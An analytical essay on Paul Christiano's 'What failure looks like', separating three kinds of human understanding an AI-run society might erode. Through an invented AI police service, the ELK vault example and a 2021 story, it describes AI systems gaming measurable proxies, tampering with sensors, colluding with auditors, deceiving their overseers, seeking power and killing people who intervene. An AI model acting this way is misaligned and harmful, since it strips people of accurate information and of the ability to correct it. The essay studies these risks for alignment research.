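# Three kinds of human understanding in the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

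## The 2019 story and three meanings of "understanding"

*What failure looks like* is an essay on the risks of artificial intelligence by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, who posted it to the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. It opens with the usual image of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thinks failure will probably look different, and tells a story in two parts. In Part I, "You get what you measure", AI systems spread through companies, police forces and legislatures. Each system pursues something that people can easily measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their society. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", so this report calls Part I "the whimper story".

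Readers often summarize the story by saying that humans stop understanding their world. This can mean that people lose track of what is really happening, that they know what is happening but not how their AI systems bring it about, or that they no longer know what they want. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a better survey of crime victims doesn't explain how a neural network works, and neither the survey nor such an explanation would help a city decide what its police are for.

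In the story, AI improves gradually enough for many institutions to adopt it along the way. If progress were much faster, Christiano expected events to look more like the usual image of AI failure, with the same basic problems occurring inside a single AI laboratory. He also wrote that none of the concerns was new. A forum reviewer, niplav, later wished that Part I had mentioned Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, or explained how the story differs from it.

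### Intent alignment

Christiano presents both parts of the essay as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. He had defined the term in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave nearly the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get the operator what the operator wanted, even though it was mistaken about what that was. He also separates the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, though he concedes that building an aligned system requires some account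 of what "what H wants" means.

In the first part of the story, a failure of intent alignment therefore mostly involves an obedient machine with the wrong target rather than a hostile one. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, spelled out the story's assumption that researchers have made enough progress to deploy powerful systems that pursue easily measured objectives, but have not learned to build systems that pursue objectives that are hard to measure. In a footnote, Clarke raised but did not pursue the worry that the story might come true even if researchers solved intent alignment.

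### How the story goes

Christiano begins with an example in which someone wants a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. That person can try many ways of persuading Bob and see which ones work, or build a good predictive model of Bob's behaviour and search for actions that the model predicts will lead him to vote for Alice. Both techniques depend on feedback, which is easy to get here because Bob's vote is a definite event that comes soon. They are powerful methods for reaching any goal that is easy to measure over a short period.

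Trial and error can't settle whether Bob *should* vote for Alice, by which Christiano means whether a vote for her would ultimately help create the kind of society Bob wants. Nothing that happens the following week will show whether Bob decided well. Whoever helps him decide has to understand what they are doing and why it should lead to a good outcome. They still need data to improve, but they also need to understand what to learn from it.

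The essay lists several more similar pairs. It is easy to measure whether a person feels less uncertain, but hard to measure whether they know more about the world. Likewise, reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than whether someone has a good life, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources.

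Researchers have since built something close to the machine for persuading Bob. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models and rate their agreement with a set of statements before and after. The team used 56,283 of the conversations to train a model that predicted, turn by turn, how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the predictor picked the one with the highest score. This is Christiano's second technique, a model of the listener plus a search. With openly available models, the technique added 2.3 percentage points of opinion change and made a small model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models,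 which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only about 0.6 points on average.

Of the instructions the team tried, a simple one to argue with facts and evidence made the models most persuasive, but it also made them less accurate. Under it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, against 78% under other instructions. The instruction didn't ask for falsehoods, and when the researchers did tell one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. This suggests that the errors were a by-product of packing in more claims. David Rand, a co-author, told *Science News* in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". That fits the whimper story fairly well, because in that story a search that rewards only getting Bob's vote can lead to him being deceived without anyone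 wanting it.

The effects had limits. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, and when they returned to participants a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate shift in opinion remained. The experiments recorded only opinions and the accuracy of claims, not whether anyone became better able to decide. That is the hard-to-measure half of Christiano's contrast, and it is not obvious what data would capture it.

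The story then moves from Bob to society, where institutions already favour goals that they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the advantage of these goals because it makes it possible to try a huge number of strategies and search over massive spaces of possible actions. Tobias Baumann, a commenter, asked why advanced AI should have this bias, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. People can still steer the future by thinking and talking about what they want, but if he is right, this will have less and less influence compared with forms of reasoning refined by trial and error.

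People try to harness this new power by means of proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, as reported crime stands in for actual crime. Proxies serve well enough at first. Under strong enough optimisation they come apart from the goals behind them, and Christiano gives four cases:

- Companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until most profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
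- Investors own shares in these companies and sometimes try to use the proceeds to affect the world, until advisers surround them who manipulate them into thinking that they have had an effect.
- Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, until they do so by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, until the laws succeed by making the problems harder to see.

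For a while people keep up by replacing proxies that they notice have gone bad and putting ad hoc restrictions on the worst abuses. But the system grows more complex, and repairing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then come to rely on trial and error for repairs too, which again optimises for something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. A city that appoints an automated auditor for its automated police has to judge the auditor by some score. Eventually the combined optimisation of millions of systems with simple goals works against any large attempt to fix the problem. Rohin Shah, another commenter, doubted that things would get this far. He read the story as assuming that human reasoning stays about as powerful as it is now, and thought that people with capable AI systems might use them to reason better.

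There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that they have and pushes for reforms that are mostly badly aimed. States that do slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites argue in good faith about whether the situation is good or bad, with some reason, because for a time people really are getting richer. The forces that take control away from humans look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems. In the end, humans have lost any real ability to influence where society goes. When their descendants spread through the stars, present human values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one. Clarke observed that this amounts to an existential catastrophe only if it involves lock-in, meaning that people can no longer reverse the situation even if they later want to,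 and that the essay does not make clear why lock-in would occur.

Part II describes AI systems that training has given a tendency to seek influence. They behave well while that serves them, and stop once humans could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang" and thinks it could develop from the situation in Part I.

### Three things a person can fail to understand

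Knowledge of the world is knowing the facts behind the reports and metrics, such as how many burglaries took place last year. Knowledge of the workings is knowing how AI systems, or institutions run by them, produce their results. Knowledge of one's values is knowing what one wants, or would want after careful thought. Each has some basis in *What failure looks like*.

The story gives the clearest support for a loss of knowledge of the world. In three of Christiano's four cases, people end up with the wrong picture of events. Laws that seem to address problems end up "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems", investors have a false belief about what their money has done, and citizens have a false sense of security. Only the case of the companies could happen even if people saw everything that was going on.

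The main evidence about whether people understand the workings is Christiano's passing mention of an "incomprehensible system" that optimises, among other things, for the appearance of prosperity. The phrase appears in a sentence about states that try to slow down, and it is hard to tell whether it refers to the software or to the whole system of firms, agencies and machines. The passage about repair, in which complexity outruns human reasoning, offers similar evidence with the same ambiguity. Part I does not discuss looking inside a neural network.

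The example of Bob is the best evidence for reading "understanding" as understanding of one's own values, though it also allows the other two meanings. Bob needs help to work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, and a system that can only persuade him will not give him that help. He may know her programme by heart and be unsure whether he would like the result. Or he may know what society he wants and lack only the facts about what Alice would do in office, in which case he needs to understand the world. His helper must understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well, which comes close to knowledge of the workings.

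Christiano never separates the three meanings. He describes legislators' systems constructing "convincing narratives about where the world is going and what's important", which covers both facts and values. He had no particular reason to separate them, since he was describing a process in which all three kinds of understanding could fail together. This becomes a problem only when a reader takes "humans no longer understand" as the point of the story and then looks for a remedy, or for a sign that the story has begun.

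The closing sentences of Part I describe a loss of influence and don't use the word "understand". Human reasoning can no longer "compete" with systematic manipulation and deception, human "control over levers of power" becomes less effective, and people lose their ability to "influence our society's trajectory". Influence here means the share of control that people have over where society goes. It is distinct from how well off they are, so people in the story can grow richer while losing it. People can also lose a competition without being ignorant, as when a political party knows exactly how it lost an election. Deception and manipulation do work through what people believe and want, so the story probably involves some loss of understanding. But the wording doesn't make clear which kind of understanding is lost, or whether that causes the loss of influence or merely accompanies it.

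### A city with an AI-run police service

An invented example helps distinguish the three meanings. A city puts an AI system in charge of policing and gives it the goal of reducing reported crime. In the year before the change, 1,000 crimes took place and the police recorded a report of each one. Some years later, there are 900 crimes a year but only 400 reports. Reports have fallen by 60% and crime by 10%. Of the 600 missing reports, 100 are for crimes that no longer happen, and 500 are for crimes that still happen but no longer appear in the figures.

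The service reached that point by trying changes and keeping those that lowered the number of reported crimes. Some changes, such as better patrol routes, prevented crimes, while others only discouraged people from reporting them. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, imagined a system that makes the crime report form longer. He expected humans to quickly realise what it was doing, and thought it would need many rounds of correction before it found a trick nobody noticed. Clarke imagined a subtler trick, in which an AI police service offers better protection to people who do not file complaints. A search that keeps whatever lowers the number of reports would keep both tricks, even if the system did not plan far ahead or bear anyone ill will.

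The example is simpler than life in one respect, since real police don't hear about every crime. American victims reported almost half of all violent victimizations to the police, ranging from 24% for rape and sexual assault to 73% for robbery, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025). The invented city ends up with 400 reports for 900 crimes, or 44%, which would look normal to an outsider who saw only that ratio. The fall from 100% should cause alarm, but seeing it requires a count of actual crimes from both periods.

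Reported crime can also diverge from actual crime under human management. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that feeds into officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, reported crime in New York was down 80% in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The source is a podcast, so these figures warrant some caution. Washington, D.C. offers a better-documented case. The city's inspector general examined police crime data from 2015 to 2025 and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of internal controls, as *Newsday* (2026) reported. The inspector general's report did not indicate fraud or intent, but it highlighted that an independent unit that had reviewed the statistics was dissolved in 2013, after which classification errors and incomplete explanations went uncorrected. Both cases show that a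 city's crime figures can become unreliable through ordinary means, but neither involved an AI system pursuing a target, so they are not evidence of what such a system would do.

In three versions of the invented city, 900 crimes take place and the police record 400. The residents of each version lack a different kind of understanding and have the other two. This separation is artificial, because someone who knows every detail of how a police service works will usually learn a good deal about crime too, and a real city would probably lose several kinds of knowledge at once.

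The uninformed city lacks knowledge of the world. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) describes the two national measures of crime in the United States. One tracks crimes reported to law enforcement, and the other uses household interviews, which also pick up unreported offences. The uninformed city has only police figures. Its residents know they want fewer people robbed and assaulted. Its engineers can explain every rule the service follows, including the one that produced the long form, but they can't tell whether the form deters time-wasters or victims. Most residents believe that crime has fallen by 60%, and the sceptics have no other figure to offer.

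The baffled city lacks knowledge of the workings. It runs a good household survey every year, so its residents know that 900 crimes took place and that the police figure is badly wrong. They want actual crime to fall and can see that it barely has. But no one can say how the service made 600 reports disappear, or why there are 100 fewer crimes than before. A model that nobody can interpret makes the decisions, and the officers who used to run the stations have retired.

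Residents of the undecided city lack knowledge of their own values. The city has the household survey, and its engineers can explain every rule in the service. Everyone can look up the 900 crimes, the 400 reports and the purpose of the long form. Residents report feeling safer than they used to, but they cannot say whether the city has become a better place overall, because they do not know how much they care about crime itself, feeling safe, and being left alone by the police. Perhaps they never thought it through, or perhaps they once had a firm view and years of soothing messages from the service have worn it away.

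## The view that people lose track of what is really happening

In a July 2020 summary of Christiano's essay, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, gave the plainest version of the view that people lose knowledge of the world. In his account, all the information that people can gather looks good: economic output is rising fast, crime is down, and surveys show people happier with their lives and with Congress. In reality, crime continues, nobody is building anything new, people's lives are miserable, and Congress governs no better than before. People keep believing the figures because AI systems supply them and nobody can check them independently.

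The original describes deception in particular institutions, and Pace extends it to every available metric at once. He also adds the miserable lives and the halt to building. He leaves out that people really do get richer for a while, and that much of the public senses that something has gone wrong.

Some loss was inevitable because Pace had cut the essay to half its length, as he told commenters on *What failure looks like*. He also warned that he had probably made most of his errors where he tried to be more concrete than Christiano. The misery is one of those more concrete details, and it changes the story. In the original, people gain wealth while they lose influence, but in Pace's version they lose both and somehow fail to notice even the state of their own lives.

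### False reports, unreadable reports and disagreement

Pace describes a world of false reports. People might also receive true reports that nobody can interpret, or understand the facts but disagree about whether things are going well. All three could happen in the invented city with the AI-run police service.

The uninformed city has false reports. A household survey would expose them, provided the service could not corrupt the survey too.

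Suppose instead that the service publishes an accurate record of everything it does. Over ten years the record grows to include thousands of contracts, software changes and data-sharing agreements with the automated courts and the automated tax office. Together these make it impossible for the city council to replace the service, but no human reader could work that out from the record. A survey wouldn't help the residents, because they already have accurate reports and can't interpret them.

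In a city with real disagreement, residents know and understand the facts. They are richer and somewhat safer than before, and the service watches them more closely. Some think the gains justify the closer watching and others don't, or they disagree about where it will lead in thirty years. They can keep disagreeing without anyone being misinformed. Each resident may also be sure of their own values, unlike the residents of the undecided city.

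False reports and uninterpretable reports both deprive people of knowledge of the world, but disagreement does not necessarily do so. How well Christiano's writing supports Pace's view therefore depends on which of these conditions Christiano had in mind.

### The exchange with Carl Shulman

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, commented in 2019 that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking it involved no robot armies, citing a *Vox* article that presented Part I as being about human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that robot armies matter in Part II but did not think they were a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals. He thought people could probably build systems that actually avoid killing anyone. For example, a system could choose actions that it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. By the time things have gone badly wrong,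 he wrote, "those videos still look fine". A person would have to engage with complicated facts "that are beyond human comprehension" to see the deep problem.

This is strong evidence that Christiano was thinking of people losing knowledge of the world. But the videos in his example are accurate, and they look fine because the robots are not killing people. People in his example receive true reports that nobody can interpret, which is different from the world Pace describes.

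Shulman asked why the videos would stay accurate. Christiano had written about a similar system that tampers with its camera, because controlling what reaches a sensor is much easier than improving the world. The tampering could be very hard to detect. An AI might work with an outside attacker, or put a copy of itself on another server to arrange it. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now confident that no AI company would build a system with this weakness.

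Christiano replied that he thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected a fairly near miss, in which they had learned to prevent the most overt failures, such as corrupted sensors and killing. Most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and respond to by giving the system a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. Someone who expects alignment to go badly has less reason to assume it would last that long, and Christiano suggested that he and Shulman might differ on this point.

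Shulman also doubted that the middle stage was stable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the manipulation. People who had lost the power to reverse it would lose nearly all control. Christiano had already conceded that the stage might be short. He wrote that Part I covers the last period in which anyone could have prevented disaster, and that an onlooker might hardly notice that period. He added that if a structure enclosing the sun exists in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048.

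### Sensors that fail without trace

Two years later, Christiano told a longer story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which the reports do become false. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. The AI systems in the story faithfully try to make things look good to people who judge the results afterwards. Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects.

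At first the boom makes sense to people. Then factories, investments and weapons become too complicated for them to evaluate, so they judge them by results. Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones arrange for a city to send messages that all is well, then let the enemy take it.

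People find these frauds and repair the incentives. They now penalize a system heavily if they discover its fraud later, and they replace the original figures with corrected audits. They use satellites to check the city's own messages, and a hundred cameras cover each camera that someone might tamper with. This works for a long time, and reports become more reliable even as the world they describe becomes harder to follow.

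Automated factories come to make parts mainly for other automated factories. Chief executives can talk as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants supply their talking points. Governments sign treaties about automated weapons, and people can tell that the treaties work, at least roughly, because no one is dying, but they don't know what the treaties do. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave some reasons to expect a world like this. AI systems may be very numerous, think very quickly, and have processed far more data about their domains than any person. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand it quite well, but they may automate deployment too.

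In this part of the story, people live in beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, but they can no longer tell a serious warning from an empty one. They train AI watchdogs to find dangers, and the watchdogs always find some. Less suspicious auditors report no problem, while more suspicious ones always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms a person could follow. An investigator can't learn whether a particular factory is dangerous from a watchdog that raises the alarm about all of them. Taking the factory apart doesn't help either, because it is full of machines whose purpose nobody can identify.

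The reports become false only at the end. Machines insert weaknesses into sensors, disrupt communications and replace training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and no report shows any of this. The ending resembles Pace's summary in that every indicator shows success and people cannot find out otherwise. But people have lost most of their control before the false reports arrive. Christiano writes that matters are already "totally out of our hands" just before the sensors fail.

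The false reports also depend on the assumption that the machines corrupt the sensors because their goal is to make the sensors show good news. Christiano notes that a system with some unrelated goal, which behaved well in training only to gain power, would not need to corrupt them. It would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled, so its takeover could happen in full view.

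In 2021 Christiano also discussed the whimper story with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo asked why people couldn't simply keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano replied that they might try and fail, or that everything might look "dandy" to them because they had permanently lost the ability to perceive or act in the real world, especially beyond Earth. The remark supports Pace's view of the final state. But Christiano was describing the period after an explosion of economic growth, a period he said he had left out of the 2019 essay because the damage would already be irreversible by then. He also mentioned perceiving and acting together, without saying that a loss of knowledge causes the rest.

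### The vault and the two reporters

All these accounts need an explanation of how a system that predicts events accurately could leave people with a false picture of them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) offers one, using the example of a vault. The paper was written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery. The system has a predictor, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show next, given recent footage and a possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage rates highly.

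Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may defeat a thief, while another may let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. Both produce the same footage and get the same rating, so the search does not favour the sequence that keeps the diamond.

Yet the predictor could not forecast the footage after the tampering unless its calculations somehow reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, information that the model uses but does not report. They consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on correct answers only in simple situations that they fully understand. They hope it will also answer truthfully in situations that people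 don't fully understand.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. For example, a person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor may record what is at each point in space. The translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching description. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

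Let *t(x)* be the true answer in situation *x* according to the predictor's calculations, and let *h(x)* be the answer a person would give. The training examples come from situations where *h(x) = t(x)*. The direct translator outputs *t* and the human simulator outputs *h*, so neither makes any errors in training. They differ only where *h(x) ≠ t(x)*, which is where people most need the truth. If the training answers contain human mistakes, a reporter that copies them scores better than one that answers truthfully. The authors estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the error rate in those examples would have to be well below one in 10,000.

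In the uninformed city, residents might ask such a reporter whether burglary has fallen. The direct translator would answer from what the police service has computed about burglaries. The human simulator would give the answer a resident would give after reading the official figures, which would confirm what the residents already believed.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the cameras, and the researchers thought it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

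The vault example gives the best argument that people would lose knowledge of the world. If people choose among systems by how the results look, they will tend to select for appearance wherever it differs from the facts. The argument does not depend on malice or on the details of policing. It concerns what training can reward, and experiments are needed to find out how often trained models mislead the people who judge them.

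The authors hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and ARC offered prizes for proposals. Some proposals added tasks that required a model to predict human behaviour, which a human simulator ought to help with. But ARC's *ELK prize results* explained that a simulator could contain its model of people in a form too scrambled to help with these tasks. The tasks would then not reveal which kind of reporter the training had produced. A forum reviewer who later looked back at ARC's announcement of the report believed the problem was still open.

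Even a full solution would deal mainly with false reports. Christiano and colleagues wanted truthful answers to questions that people can already ask, and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. They accepted that important events might happen that people could neither understand nor ask about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the authors, gave the example of a robber who steals a diamond using complicated new technology. People may never understand how the robbery worked, but they can understand that the diamond is gone.

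The authors thought this might be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, did not object to collecting true answers on matters people are competent to judge. He worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that they are competent on every matter of interest. In the city with the accurate but unreadable record, a direct translator would truthfully answer any question about any contract, but that would save the city only if someone thought to ask whether the council could still replace the police service.

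### What the original text describes

The 2019 essay describes false reports, as in its police and investor examples, but Christiano introduces nearly all of these outcomes with the word "eventually". Before then, the reports may be broadly true.

The invented city can show how the change might happen. Suppose the police service starts with easy, real improvements, such as better patrols. Crime falls from 1,000 to 900, and so does the number of reports. Residents are safer and have an accurate picture. The service then runs out of easy improvements and starts to discourage complaints. Reports fall from 900 to 400 while crime stays at 900. The target was the same throughout, but the number of reports stopped matching the amount of crime once the service began discouraging complaints.

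That would explain how people in the story can be getting richer "for a while". The wealth may also be real while other reports are false, since a city government can pay residents well and lie to them about burglary. Christiano writes that people "really will be getting richer", so at least during that period some of the good figures are accurate. This counts against a reply that a defender of Pace could make, that the wealth is itself an illusion because one of the system's goals is to "appear to be prosperous".

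The essay has much less about true reports that nobody can interpret. Its mentions of an "incomprehensible system" and of repairs that become too hard for human reasoning suggest the idea. Christiano made this condition central in his replies to Shulman and developed it at length only in 2021.

Christiano discusses real disagreement separately. He expects "genuine ambiguity and uncertainty" among intellectual elites, including legitimate arguments about whether the long-term purposes that AI systems pursue are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. More accurate crime statistics would not settle such an argument, because it is partly about which purposes are worse. The disagreement may still contribute to lock-in if people argue until they can no longer act.

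Readers of the essay had a small version of the same argument in 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events, and thought that civilisation had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything that short-term feedback can't measure. Donald Hobson expected AI systems of this kind to be not much more powerful or worse aligned than modern capitalism. Both could observe the same society without machines hiding it from them. Pace's version leaves little room for an argument like theirs, because all the evidence anyone can gather points to success.

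## The view that people stop knowing how AI systems get their results

Pace's summary is about facts, such as whether crime has really fallen. Residents of the baffled city know those facts from their household survey and lack only an explanation of how the police service works. They might be able to manage without that explanation by replacing the service.

Suppose the residents try two new police services for a year each and keep the one with the lower crime count in the household survey. The first cuts the number of crimes from 900 to 800, and victims tell the interviewers about all of them. The second leaves the number at 900 but makes people nervous about talking to strangers, so a fifth of crimes go unmentioned and the survey finds only 720. The city hires the second. The survey was accurate until the residents began using it to choose police services. Nobody notices the mistake because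 nobody can explain how either service gets its results.

People who can't tell why an AI system succeeds have to choose it by some measure of success, and a system may do well on that measure in a way they would not want. If so, false reports result from people no longer knowing how the systems work. This is the best reason to think that losing this knowledge is the loss that matters. The argument assumes that cheating is sometimes easier than doing the job. Where honest work is the easiest way to score well, people can safely choose by results, as they do when they pick a bakery.

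*What failure looks like* gives this view some support, both in the passage on repair and in a remark in Part II. There Christiano suggests that avoiding "end-to-end optimization" (training a whole system only on its final results) could improve people's understanding of the reasoning that emerges, "and hence control over" it.

### Four senses of knowing the workings

Someone who asks how the police service works could want to know any of four things:

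- The model's internal computations, meaning the arithmetic that turns its inputs into decisions and what the parts of that arithmetic represent. Interpretability research studies these.
- Its reasons for one decision, such as why it sent no car to a particular burglary on Tuesday night.
- Why a plan should succeed. If the service proposes to close two stations and put more officers at the bus depot, someone should be able to explain why this would reduce robbery.
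- How an institution made of many such systems behaves. The police service may make fewer minor arrests because the automated courts are slow, while the courts close courtrooms because arrests are falling. Each has a sensible reason, and together they may stop enforcing some laws without anyone having decided that they should.

A person can know one of these and not the others. An engineer who could trace every computation might still not know whether closing the stations will work, because that depends on what robbers do. A mayor who has seen the plan tried elsewhere might understand why it should work but know nothing about the model that proposed it.

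Christiano's statement that we need to understand "what we are doing and why it will yield good ..." is mainly about why a plan should succeed. Bob's helper needs reason to believe that this way of helping him will lead to the society he wants.

The other senses of understanding matter when an AI system helps. "What we are doing" then means what the system does, so people need to know its reasons for particular decisions. If they can't rely on the reasons it gives, they may also need to examine its computations.

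The essay's "incomprehensible system" is probably an institution, or a whole economy of institutions. In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, Christiano also used "incomprehensible" for an "AI world-outside-the-gates" undergoing explosive growth, which is hard to read as a single piece of software. Part II of the essay describes a similar case, in which governments and armies automate and human control comes to depend on a complicated system with many moving parts. Military leaders may one day give an order and find that nothing happens. They could be surprised by this even if they understood each program in the chain of command.

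### Who works by trial and error?

The exchange with Ngo began in January 2021, when he published a critique of the whimper story. He took it to be about narrow AI systems, each trained on one metric in one domain, and doubted that such systems could do what the story requires. For example, a company could hardly train a system on whether a type of extortion will lead to an arrest months later. A police system would have to keep surveys from revealing its failures while people looked for ways to expose them. Ngo thought this would take reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a human's. But he thought developers should find it easier to teach vague goals to a system that general, so it would be less likely to pursue easily measured ones.

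Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness. He confirmed that the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, have a detailed understanding of the world. Ngo thought this undermined the essay's main argument, that some goals require understanding and not just trial and error. In his view, a system with such an understanding wouldn't need to proceed by trial and error. Its developers would train it on tasks with quick feedback, and it would then apply the same reasoning skills to tasks with slow feedback.

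Christiano accepted that the system understands what it is doing. He wrote that "it's only us who are operating by trial and error". People don't understand what the system is doing, so they determine what it does by trying out different systems and picking one. They may be able to find a suitable system this way for some goals, but he saw no plausible way to do it for others.

I think of a client who picks a financial adviser by last year's returns.

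The adviser may understand the markets well, but the client can't tell whether the returns came from skill, luck or fraud. The adviser's understanding helps the client only if the adviser is trying to help, and last year's returns are poor evidence of that.

The two then argued about what training would teach. Ngo expected developers to train systems on a wide range of instructions until they learned to follow instructions in general, which would not favour easily measured goals. Christiano thought a system might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Both systems would produce results that look good, even over long periods, so he did not think developers could test which training methods produce the one they want. The problem resembles that of the two reporters in the vault example. A researcher who could read the computations might be able to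 tell the systems apart, so this part of the argument for the whimper story depends most directly on what happens inside a model.

Ngo replied that choosing by long-term results is "a very weak force". He argued that almost all human optimisation comes from intentional design combined with rapid trial and error over days or weeks, because waiting a year to see which system did best is so slow. He also thought that an AI would be bad at fooling people during most of its training, so it would probably learn to do what they say before it could learn to pretend to. Christiano expected people to rely heavily on trying several strategies and seeing what works, and thought that models were already responding to quirks in how people evaluated them. They also disagreed about how closely training feedback would resemble deployment feedback, the slower judgements people make about a system in use.

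Their disagreement is partly about how much people will still know about how AI systems work. Intentional design requires developers to understand something about why their methods produce the behaviour they want. If Ngo is right about how much design contributes, people will choose with some understanding of why the methods work, even if they can't follow each computation.

Ngo later added a note to his critique saying that he seemed to have misread the story and no longer fully endorsed that section. He told Christiano that he was much more sympathetic to the argument now that he no longer took "trial-and-error" to mean that the systems understood the world poorly. He still had some doubts, and complained in particular that a great deal depended on an idea of "natural generalisation" that the essay had not explored. Christiano agreed that the idea was critical and that he had not really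 explored it.

### CompStat and the people who could be questioned

Clarke uses CompStat to argue that human institutions have an advantage that AI systems may lack. Most human institutions are "at least somewhat interpretable", so people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught, as eventually happened in New York. Machine learning systems are hard to interpret, so their tampering may be harder to catch. The advantage is mainly that people can give reasons for particular decisions, as an officer can when asked.

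Clarke's figures, a reported fall of 80% in one year against a real fall of about 40%, are less reliable than the argument they support. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, write that the New York City Police Department publicised a 79.67% fall in index crime, a standard group of serious offences. But that was the total fall since 1990, so Clarke's "one year" is probably a mistake. The podcast behind the 40% is probably Reply All's *The Crime Machine, Part I* (2018) or its sequel. Both tell the history of CompStat largely through interviews with police officers, which can show that manipulation happened but cannot reliably measure its extent.

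A story that Edwin Raymond, a transit officer, told Reply All is a good example of questioning an institution. Raymond found a 16-year-old girl in the cells and asked her why she was there. She had gone through a subway turnstile with a friend. The arresting officer told him that she had a warrant, that he didn't know what for, and that he was meeting his quota. Raymond asked the girl again and learned that an officer had ticketed her on her birthday for standing on a corner. She had ignored the ticket, and it had turned into a warrant. Raymond looked into other warrants and found that many came from tickets his colleagues had written to meet their own quotas. No one had described this pattern to him, but he came to understand it through a few conversations and some searching of records.

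In March 2012, Eterno and colleagues emailed a survey to 4,069 retired officers and analysed 1,770 of the 1,962 replies. They concluded that pressure from management and misuse of the performance system were key explanations for the manipulation of crime reports. HuffPost reported that 25% of officers who retired before 1995 had personally observed unethical crime reporting, compared with 28% of those who retired between 1995 and 2001 and over half of those who retired in 2002 or later. These are shares of officers who saw at least some manipulation, so they don't show how many crimes were left out of the figures.

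The Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies* defends CompStat, crediting it with driving crime down by 77%, and disputes an earlier survey of retired commanders by two of the same researchers. Both sides could be partly right, since a department can prevent a lot of crime and misreport some of what remains. Clarke, too, thinks CompStat made cities much safer at first.

Some of the evidence Eterno and colleagues collected fits Clarke's argument well. Officers made secret recordings. In one, made by Adrian Schoolcraft, supervisors told whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to return to the station house. The department's internal investigation later confirmed Schoolcraft's allegations. These officers knew how the system worked because they were part of it, and they were willing to talk.

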